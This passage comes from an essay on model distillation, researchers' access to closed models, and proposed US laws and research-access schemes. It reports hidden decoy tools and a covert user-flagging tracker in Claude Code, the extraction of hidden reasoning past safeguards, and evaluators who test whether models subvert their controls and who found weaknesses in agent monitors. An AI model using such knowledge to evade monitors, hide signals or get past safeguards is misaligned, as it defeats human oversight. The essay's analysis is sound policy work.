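Claude Code provides two more examples. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, revealing the fake tools it had invented to spoil copiers' data. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the leak and blamed human error. *Claude Code source leak* (alex000kim, 2026) found that the program sent Anthropic's servers a request to add these decoys to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request.

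A researcher might measure how often Claude calls tools that don't exist, a common error in AI agents. If Claude called one of Anthropic's decoy tools, the researcher would count this as a mistake, even though Claude had correctly followed its instructions. The decoys could also harm researchers who train an open model on their own Claude Code sessions, just as they could harm someone trying to copy Claude.

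The damage was limited because the code applied only to Anthropic's own command-line program, when it connected directly to Anthropic and the company had the feature switched on. It didn't affect researchers who used the ordinary API. The leak also doesn't show how many sessions received the decoys. But alex000kim estimated that someone serious about copying the model could find a way round the decoys after about an hour with the source code, while an academic who had never heard of them would have had no reason to look.

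At the end of June, users discovered that Claude Code was also secretly marking some requests. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that it had done so since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. If a user connected through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address was linked to China or a Chinese AI developer. It then recorded the result by changing the date format in the system prompt and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with a nearly identical character. Anthropic had disguised the code and left it out of the release notes.

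An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, called the tracker an experiment meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said stronger measures had since replaced it and the company was removing it. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work because of the discovery.

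The altered apostrophe probably had little effect on Claude's answers. But a researcher using a proxy in Shanghai and a colleague in Boston could have unknowingly run the same experiment with slightly different prompts. Thereallo, the developer who analysed the code, argued in remarks quoted by Belanger that it mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". Thereallo suggested that Anthropic could have sent the same information openly and documented it.

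Hidden interventions also make ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Claude Code's performance declined for about a month in the spring of 2026. Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and later admitted to engineering errors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Once a company has secretly weakened a model on purpose, outsiders can reasonably suspect it of doing so again whenever the model's scores fall.

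Anthropic handled a more recent change much better. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU law. Claude previously used only a random number to choose between equally suitable words, but the watermark also uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic found no effect on quality. The change could still matter to someone who asks the same question 100 times to estimate a probability, because the replies may no longer be fully independent. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect words when there is only one right choice, so short factual answers may hardly change. Because the company disclosed the method, researchers at least know to check for these effects.

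### Terms, warnings and bans

Researchers may also avoid work that a provider could punish. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this might cover a linguist who uses Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts poems by metre. Anthropic probably wouldn't object, but a university's lawyers might still worry that the project breaches the terms.

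Providers have rarely enforced such terms. In "The distillation panic" on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that the open-source community used to be very worried about losing API access for research and public datasets. But before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent case in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts. This record should reassure academics somewhat, but they still don't know where the limit is. That uncertainty also affects cautious people most, whereas Anthropic justified Fable's hidden restriction by saying it would hinder "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

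OpenAI's warnings to o1 users in September 2024 show how vague a limit can be. The emails accused people of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". Landymore reports that some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", while others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. These users were guessing, so the real trigger may have been narrower. But a scientist who studies how models reason can hardly avoid the word, and Landymore notes that the policy is a problem for people who attack models to make them safer.

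Anthropic now sets out its limits more clearly in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which says that attempts to extract even the model's summarised thinking count as distillation. It also says that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A researcher who uploads a paper about extracting reasoning might therefore set them off. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when the model changes. API customers get a code showing that the model has stopped, and can choose whether to pass the request to a weaker model.

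People can report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button, but Anthropic says these reports help it improve the filters and doesn't promise a decision on each case. It has a verification programme for cybersecurity work and plans to consider wider access for biology, but the page mentions nothing similar for people who study distillation. An account ban would do more harm than a blocked request, because it could end an experiment halfway through. Very fast bans work well against copiers but give a wrongly accused researcher no time to explain. Toner expects that many possible measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity.

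Some researchers, such as those in China, can't get an account and have to rely on resellers. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks the idea that all such accounts carry out systematic distillation is probably overblown. The US government also briefly cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff, from the company's top models before reversing the decision. A foreign doctoral student at an American university could have lost access in the middle of a study.

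### Research that trains on closed models

Much open research, including Ai2's work on its Olmo models, depends on training on closed models' outputs. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini in some way. His example is a tool for converting PDFs, and he names olmOCR as a real tool of this kind.

Research on distillation also needs these outputs. Gudibande and colleagues, the *s1* team, and Javaheri and colleagues all used outputs from closed models. If providers had blocked all such work, they would know less about which of their defences fail.

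### Whether open-weight models can stand in

Developers can reply that open-weight models meet most of these needs, which is true for many studies. Anyone who runs such a model can read its log-probabilities and full traces, write the start of its replies, and be sure nobody has changed it since the last experiment. Libon and colleagues and Javaheri and colleagues used open-weight models for their main experiments. For general questions, such as how distillation works or whether changing a trace can change an answer, open-weight models are often better than closed ones because other researchers can repeat the work exactly.

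Open models are much less useful for questions about a particular closed model. Carlini and colleagues developed their method on open models, but they had to query OpenAI's models to find the size of their hidden layers. Results also vary between models, as they did between the Llama and Qwen students in Javaheri's experiments. A finding about the calibration of gpt-oss can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is overconfident, even though OpenAI made both.

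Faithfulness may be the hardest property to study in a substitute model. Korbak and colleagues warn that training methods can change how much a model's trace reveals, and outsiders don't know how most closed models were trained. They also expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A weaker open-weight model may have to write out a plan that a frontier model could work out internally, so researchers who tested only the weaker model could overestimate how well monitoring works on the models that pose the greatest risk.

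The supply of good substitutes is also uncertain, because many come from the Chinese companies accused of extraction. Lambert warns that hasty American rules against distillation could effectively remove nearly all Chinese open-weight models, and that Western academics would be among those hurt most. He estimates that new models would take at least six months to build and win wide use. China could also restrict access itself. Thorbecke cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

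## Is unauthorised distillation unlawful, and would new rules spare research?

No US law plainly forbids a company from training a model on the answers of another company's model. Several laws cover things that copiers often do in the process, such as opening accounts under false names, and the major developers' terms of service forbid customers from training competing models. Two bills in Congress would punish foreign distillers but not researchers in the United States. Neither bill exempts research, so a university group in another country would depend on the developer's permission.

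### Existing US law

Copyright gives developers little help. Tiwari, a law student who reviewed the question for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A model's reply therefore generally has no copyright to infringe, whether the copier is a rival company or a university. If the reply reproduces part of a book, the claim belongs to the book's author, not the developer.

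Trade secret law forbids people to acquire valuable secrets by improper means. A model's weights may qualify as a secret. The answers it gives to any paying customer seem unlikely to, but *Compulife v. Newman* suggests that collecting them in bulk could still be unlawful. Compulife had a public website that gave insurance quotes, and the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million of them and built a competing service. Although anybody could look up a single quote, the appeals court accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret. It reasoned that the public had implicit permission to look up as many quotes as a person could by hand, but that using a bot to collect far more could be improper. In 2024 it affirmed that the scraping was improper.

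A developer could argue that millions of automated queries are improper in the same way. Tiwari points out that a distiller, unlike the Compulife defendants, pays for access and has express permission to send queries. Another difference is that the 43 million quotes were part of the database, whereas no number of answers amounts to a model's weights. Toner suggests a narrower theory, under which a rival who uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might have acquired a trade secret improperly.

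Hidden reasoning fits trade secret law better, because developers keep it secret and a copier has to defeat a safeguard to read it. If Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot and DeepSeek are true, Anthropic might have a reasonable claim. But the academics who exposed hidden reasoning in August 2026 also had to defeat a safeguard. They reported the flaw and weren't building a product, which would presumably count in their favour, but they couldn't be sure of that when they began.

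A foreign rival could also face sanctions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This law requires the President to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from serious theft of US trade secrets, if the theft significantly threatens national security or economic stability. The government first used it in February 2026. A university group that extracted answers for a paper would hardly pose such a threat. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's extracted abilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

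Contract law gives a developer its clearest claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a company that buys transcripts from a data broker, as SenseTime allegedly did, may not have broken one. A developer can therefore enforce its terms more easily against a university team that accepted them under its own name than against a rival that used a reseller and may never have accepted them.

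The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Tiwari argues that someone with a valid account and a paid subscription is authorised, even when using the model for a forbidden purpose. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says violations are "likely present" in campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access controls. These views are compatible because they describe different conduct. An academic with one valid account is probably safe under this law, but most of the operators in the 2026 cases probably aren't.

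Scientists in China are in a more awkward position. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that a House committee identified intermediaries that offer Tsinghua University and Peking University access to closed American models. A scientist who used such an intermediary might have evaded a developer's controls without distilling anything.

### What the government has done so far

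The White House memorandum of 23 April (NSTM-4) promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, work with them on best practices and help them coordinate their defences. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against foreign actors, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), but it didn't impose any.

Officials mention the Entity List more than any other measure. Suppliers need a licence to send certain American goods and technology to a company on this list, and the government normally refuses to grant one. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer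 over distillation. When Reuters asked about distillation in November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

The restriction that did take effect, on 19 November, concerns computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies whether or not the Chinese company has distilled anything. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the rule to hinder the pre-training of new flagship models, while developers' own defences against distillation affect post-training sooner.

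### The bills and their definitions

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated its cost in May. In June Huizenga offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to another bill. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), the BLADE Act or S. 5252, followed in August with sponsors from both parties. According to Tiwari, both bills were still in committee in November.

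A third, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, became public in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

| | H.R. 8283 (June text) | BLADE Act | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
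| Whom it targets | Foreign people and organisations | Foreign people and organisations | Those in or controlled from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, and others NIST names |
| What counts as an attack | Extraction that evades controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms against training | The same | NIST would decide |
| Entity List | A government committee votes on each case | Listing is mandatory | Not part of the proposal |
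| Freezing of US assets | The President may order it | The President must order it, unless he grants a waiver | Not part of the proposal |
| Exemption for research | Only what the model's owner permits | Only what the model's owner permits | Would depend on NIST's definition |

Under H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. The extraction must meet at least one of three conditions: it bypasses the owner's controls, it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or it violates terms that specifically prohibit using outputs for such training. A breach of those terms would therefore count even without deception.

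Neither bill sets a minimum scale, so a thousand queries could qualify. Evidence of purpose can include the number, pattern and timing of the queries, their focus on particular abilities, and the use of several accounts, but none of these is required.

Both bills cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, whatever country that person is in. Suppose Anthropic's terms do forbid the linguist from training her poem-sorting program on Claude's answers. Neither bill applies to her if she works in Boston, but both could if she is a British citizen working in Edinburgh. The BLADE Act treats everyone located in the United States as a US person, so it would spare a Chinese doctoral student in Boston but not a collaborator in Beijing.

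The government would be very unlikely to pursue the linguist, and the Congressional Budget Office expects H.R. 8283 to affect very few additional people and organisations. A more realistic case is the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a Qwen model on responses from OpenAI's o1. If a Chinese team repeated that study after either bill became law, and OpenAI's terms forbade it, the project would meet the definition. The team's paper would supply most of the evidence, whereas a company that kept quiet about its training data would be much harder to identify, so a law that treats the two alike gives scientists a reason to say less about their methods.

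The BLADE Act would make this worse because it removes most of the government's discretion. The Commerce Department would have to add any organisation it identified as an attacker to the Entity List, and the President would have to freeze that organisation's US assets or explain a waiver to Congress. Just Security argues that optional sanctions work better even against companies, because the government can offer to withhold them if the company stops.

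Both bills also cover foreign resellers who knowingly give people in China access that a developer's location rules prohibit, whether or not those customers distil anything. An exception protects services that disguise users' locations to help them reach the internet for free expression, but it wouldn't protect a business that sells accounts. Chinese scientists who rely on such resellers could therefore lose access even if nobody accused them of extraction.

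The bills are less clear about companies that only buy transcripts. The conditions in H.R. 8283 apply to "querying", which a buyer doesn't do. Those in the Senate's BLADE Act apply to "extraction", which might cover buyers more easily, but neither bill explicitly covers them.

### Protecting research in the bills

Both bills describe authorised training as a "legitimate research method", which is welcome, but the model's owner decides what is authorised. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects to giving owners this power. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, and they forbid many uses that pose little security risk. As the bills stand, a developer could expose a foreign study to US sanctions by changing its terms of service.

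Maldonado's proposed definition requires both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Her definition would not cover the linguist in Edinburgh, who used her own name. It would also exclude a foreign company that distilled a model openly from its own account, but the developer could identify that company, close its account and sue it for breach of contract. The definition would cover operators who use false accounts, who are the hardest to deal with by private means.

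The bills would create a public list of attackers, and she also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on it. Both bills bar the Commerce Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission. This protects details that might help future copiers evade detection, but it might also leave an accused university unable to see or answer the evidence against it.

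Tiwari criticises the bills as too narrow, because they ignore American companies that distil each other's models. Neither bill would have consequences for xAI, which Elon Musk admitted had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. She proposes a federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction that aims to replicate a competitor's model, even when the copier has paid for access. The law would exempt legitimate research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking. She thinks courts could identify prohibited extraction by its volume, pattern and purpose. But volume and pattern would be unreliable guides, since a careful study of one model can involve over 100,000 repetitive requests. Courts would have to rely mostly on purpose, which is easier to establish for a company selling a rival product than for a laboratory that might later sell one.

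The AI Cyber Defense Act leaves the definition of distillation attacks to NIST, which would first have to separate them from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. NIST's standards would be voluntary, so a mistake in them would do less damage than one in a sanctions law. Still, companies might use the standards to decide whose accounts to block, so academics would have good reason to comment on the drafts.

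### Whether distillation is legitimate

People who want tougher rules argue that copiers profit from research they didn't pay for. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. Developers also warn that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and so might help someone make a biological weapon. IAPS points to evidence that the Chinese military is seeking AI systems, including DeepSeek's models.

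Of the three arguments, only the economic one is specific to distillation. A company can leave out safeguards whether it copied its model or built it independently, and an army can use either kind. Distillation makes these problems worse only to the extent that it produces better models sooner, and nobody outside the companies has been able to measure how much it does. IAPS notes the disagreement but thinks the potential harm justifies acting as a precaution.

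In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert would call what some Chinese companies do jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. He expects Chinese companies to continue even if the United States bans this abuse, in which case the ban would mostly restrain people who obey it.

The two sanctions bills wouldn't restrict Americans' own distillation, but they could hurt American research. If the President froze Alibaba's assets and banned dealings with it, American companies that had built products on its open-weight models would face difficult legal questions, as Just Security acknowledges. A university laboratory that runs Alibaba's Qwen models would presumably face them too. Much of the research on defences against distillation has used Qwen models, so the sanctions could delay that research.

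Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles, and media organisations and artists are suing AI companies over such training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case that Tiwari discusses, a court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. The same reasoning would allow distillation from honestly obtained outputs but condemn paying for them with stolen cards. The comparison isn't exact, because the writers had copyright in their books but no contract with Anthropic, while Anthropic has a contract with its customers but probably no copyright in Claude's replies.

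Chinese officials make a similar distinction, at least in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official cited by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers also seem unsure where the boundary lies, and have since asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

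Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI companies, but gives no details. These might include the limits on foreign access to China's best models that Beijing was reportedly considering anyway.

Toner told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract abilities from American models, and she wants developers and the government to work together against it. But she thinks other factors matter at least as much to China's progress, including real innovation and other kinds of theft. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Toner therefore prefers measures that also help against hacking and misuse, such as sharing intelligence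 about threats. She warns that a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if it restricted how American companies sell their products or took staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

The evidence so far seems to support acting against fraudulent accounts now, because they are a problem whatever the copiers gain from them. It gives much less support for making ordinary training on a model's outputs an offence.

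### Sharing information between competitors

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors, particularly about customers. This has limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell each other about distillation. Toner says the companies share some information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 but that, according to people in the industry, legal departments advise sharing as little as possible.

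According to Just Security, courts would probably allow companies to share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent network. But companies would have to assess each arrangement separately, and cautious lawyers slow this down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress put that assurance into the 2015 act. Just Security and Toner recommend similar guidance for AI, and Just Security also recommends that Congress write it into law. The 2015 act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

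Clearer permission to share warnings would let companies respond faster, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly reports an academic's account and the others act on the warning, the academic could lose access to several leading models at once. Guidance on sharing could reduce this risk by directing companies to pass on corrections too.

### Laws that require disclosure

While Congress considers how to protect models, other laws and proposals would make developers reveal more about them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators, who must protect any trade secrets in it. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

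The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House on 23 July, focuses on severe risks, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, write risk management plans, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. In September the bill was waiting for a committee hearing. The larger draft it came from would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, and one of the draft's sponsors lists AB 2013 among the laws affected. Outsiders might then learn more about a model's dangers but less about the data used to train it.

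Duties to summarise training data and report incidents conflict with protection against extraction less than they seem to. A summary doesn't contain the worked answers that copiers want, and an incident report is even less useful to them. A summary could also help expose distillation if it had to name the models whose outputs a developer used.

Toner would decide who sees a disclosure by how sensitive it is. Companies could publish what is harmless, give the results of cyber and biological weapons tests directly to the government, and show the most sensitive material to an independent auditor who works on their premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could check a company's claims without taking the evidence away. Other scientists would still have to trust the auditor, because they couldn't repeat the work.

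## Which forms of access and publication could serve both aims?

Developers can support most outside research without giving everyone a model's hidden reasoning. Universities that need training data can often get it from open-weight models, and developers can let people study hidden reasoning without letting them keep copies. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this for a few evaluators, but their programmes for ordinary academics mostly offer free use of the standard product. When a study needs a closed model, the developer still decides who gets access.

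### What research programmes offer now

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) both describe grants of about $1,000 in API credits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets out the rules for scientists using the chatbot in their work, and Anthropic has an AI for Science program.

| Programme | What it provides | Who can apply | Limits by country |
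|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year | People at universities and other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Only countries where OpenAI offers its API |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free use of ChatGPT's advanced features | Faculty and postdocs in science, engineering or mathematics who have published in the past three years | Only eligible institutions in supported countries |
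| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 of API credits | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Only countries where Claude is available |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits, in an amount Anthropic chooses | Researchers whose proposals pass a biosecurity check | No legal residents of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries |

The two API programmes make research cheaper, but their credits pay for models that anyone can already buy access to, so participants presumably see the same reasoning summaries as other customers. The credits also don't go far, since $1,000 provides less than a cent per request for a study that needs 128,000 requests.

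OpenAI invites research proposals on how its models work internally, including what can be inferred about how the company trained them. But participants must follow the ordinary usage policies, and their only recourse if they lose their accounts is to appeal. Anthropic also enforces its normal rules against participants, and it directs people who study jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to a separate bug bounty programme. It makes exceptions for some close collaborators of its employees, so a critic with no contacts at the company is less likely to get one.

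Publication terms vary. OpenAI tells applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply. Recipients of Anthropic's AI for Science credits must take part in the company's surveys and interviews and let it use their names in publicity.

### Structured access and verified accounts

In 2022 Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer keeps control of a model and lets people use it in particular ways. An ordinary API is a simple example. In a 2023 report, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager concluded that many studies by outside researchers require more access than a commercial API provides, and they proposed special APIs for research.

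A developer could check researchers' identities and employers, then give them back some of the features it has withdrawn from the public. Log-probabilities would be the easiest to restore, because calibration studies need them but distillation can be done without them. Prefill is riskier because people can use it to get harmful replies, but a developer could allow it for a registered experiment. Full reasoning traces would be the hardest to release safely, because they are useful to researchers and copiers in similar quantities.

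### The quota problem

Suppose a developer gives each verified academic a quota of full traces. A study of whether traces are faithful might use 500 questions in two versions and ask each version five times, for a total of 5,000 traces. The *s1* team trained a useful student model on only 1,000, so a quota large enough for the study would also allow distillation on that scale.

The study, however, needs many answers to a few questions, while a distiller gets more from a wide range of questions. In the Oxford experiments on distillation and reinforcement learning, student models trained on several solutions to each problem did no better than those trained on one. A developer could therefore limit the number of distinct questions but allow many answers to each. A quota of 500 questions with 20 answers each would give the academic 10,000 traces, but might improve a student model little more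 than 500 traces would. This evidence comes from small models and mathematics, though, and 500 good examples could still bring out a narrow skill in a strong model.

Identity checks work better against large operations. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked solutions to train its smaller R1 models. At 5,000 solutions per person, a rival would need 160 verified academics to collect as many. A professional operator can easily open 160 accounts with stolen cards, but would find it much harder to recruit 160 scientists willing to risk their careers.

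Verified identities would also help developers see which accounts belong together. Javaheri and colleagues think a developer could recognise distillation more easily from a set of related queries than from a single one. But existing checks of this kind seem to catch copiers only after the copying has happened, partly because copiers spread their queries over many accounts. Verified researchers could declare their colleagues and projects at the start, and the developer could apply one limit to the whole project. Anthropic already recommends that a research programme with many members open a single account and share its credits.

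A shared limit has to specify who shares it. If it covers a whole university, the computer scientists may use it up before a linguist gets access. If it covers only one project, several projects can combine their traces. They can also collect traces from more than one developer, and the developers would notice only if they told each other which researchers they had given access to.

A researcher's stated purpose is the least reliable test, since a distiller can write a convincing proposal. An honest academic can also finish a study, join a start-up and take the data with them. The developer could ask for the questions in advance and require the researcher to delete the traces afterwards, but it can't inspect a private hard drive to confirm the deletion.

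Identity checks and shared limits could separate academics from a campaign the size of Alibaba's, but not from a two-person start-up with a university address. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where student models learned about as much from reasoning rebuilt out of ordinary summaries as from full traces, so a small team would gain little from 1,000 exact traces. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment suggests that exact traces can be more useful in that field, so a developer could leave cybersecurity out of the quota.

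### Running the researcher's code at the developer

The developer can avoid most of the quota problem by keeping the traces and releasing only results. The researcher sends a program, the developer runs it on its own computers with full access to the model's outputs, and somebody checks the results before they are released. Helen Toner's proposal for auditors who work on a company's premises uses the same idea. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes "a secure, on-site environment" that the company has arranged for its outside assessors. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's research programme for academics offers anything similar.

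Very little information has to leave the developer's systems. If a trace has 5,000 tokens of about four characters each, 1,000 traces contain about 20 million characters. A yes or no for each of 500 questions fits into 63 bytes, the size of 63 characters of plain text. The developer would have to limit the size of the results, because a dishonest program could hide text in what looks like a table of numbers. A small enough limit would make distillation impractical whatever the researcher intended.

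The drawback of this arrangement is that the researcher doesn't see the data. People often discover what is wrong with an experiment by reading a few dozen outputs, and an automatic grader may misjudge traces without anyone noticing. It would help to let the researcher read a sample under supervision on the developer's premises. The researcher also has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right model. As a partial check, the researcher could include some questions already put to the model through the public API, because the final answers should be similar.

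Researchers could publish their code as well as their results. Another team could then ask the developer to rerun the code, which is closer to ordinary scientific practice than relying on the developer's own report.

### Safe harbours

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The group also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies wouldn't have to approve their own critics.

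OpenAI's appeals process is much weaker than this because it begins after the researcher has lost access. Anthropic's exemption for collaborators protects people in advance, but only those an employee is willing to sponsor.

A safe harbour gives copiers no additional outputs, but it could delay action against a copier who poses as a researcher. That matters because fast bans are one of the more promising defences. The company could reduce this risk by protecting only registered projects and by freezing a suspicious account while it contacts the researcher. Written permission might also help foreign academics if Congress passes the two bills against distillation, since both exempt whatever the model's owner allows.

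### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

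METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the fullest access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

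Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may see checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems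 such as deception.

The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

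These terms let assessors see less than an employee can. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that assessors cannot access the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. None of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the kind METR had proposed.

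Even limited access can reveal problems that no customer could find. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Someone trying to copy a model would learn little from a published summary of that work.

Embedded evaluators still can't replace a research community. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Many independent groups would try many more settings than a dozen people working within an agreed scope.

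### Open-weight teachers

A university that wants to train a student model can use a teacher model whose owner permits distillation. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised, even though its members include companies that complain about adversarial distillation. The university can then publish its traces, code and student model so that others can repeat the whole experiment.

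Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, which shows that training on open-weight models works well beyond academia. The teacher model's owner permanently releases the entire model, but makes that decision once for everyone and then has no say over which academics can use it.

The arrangement is more complicated if the teacher learned from a closed model without permission. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude's reasoning, a university that trains on Kimi K3 may pass on some of Claude's ability without having broken any agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic can do little about this once the weights are public, so it has to stop the original extraction. Sanctions on the teacher's owner could also interrupt the university's work.

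### Delayed and partial publication

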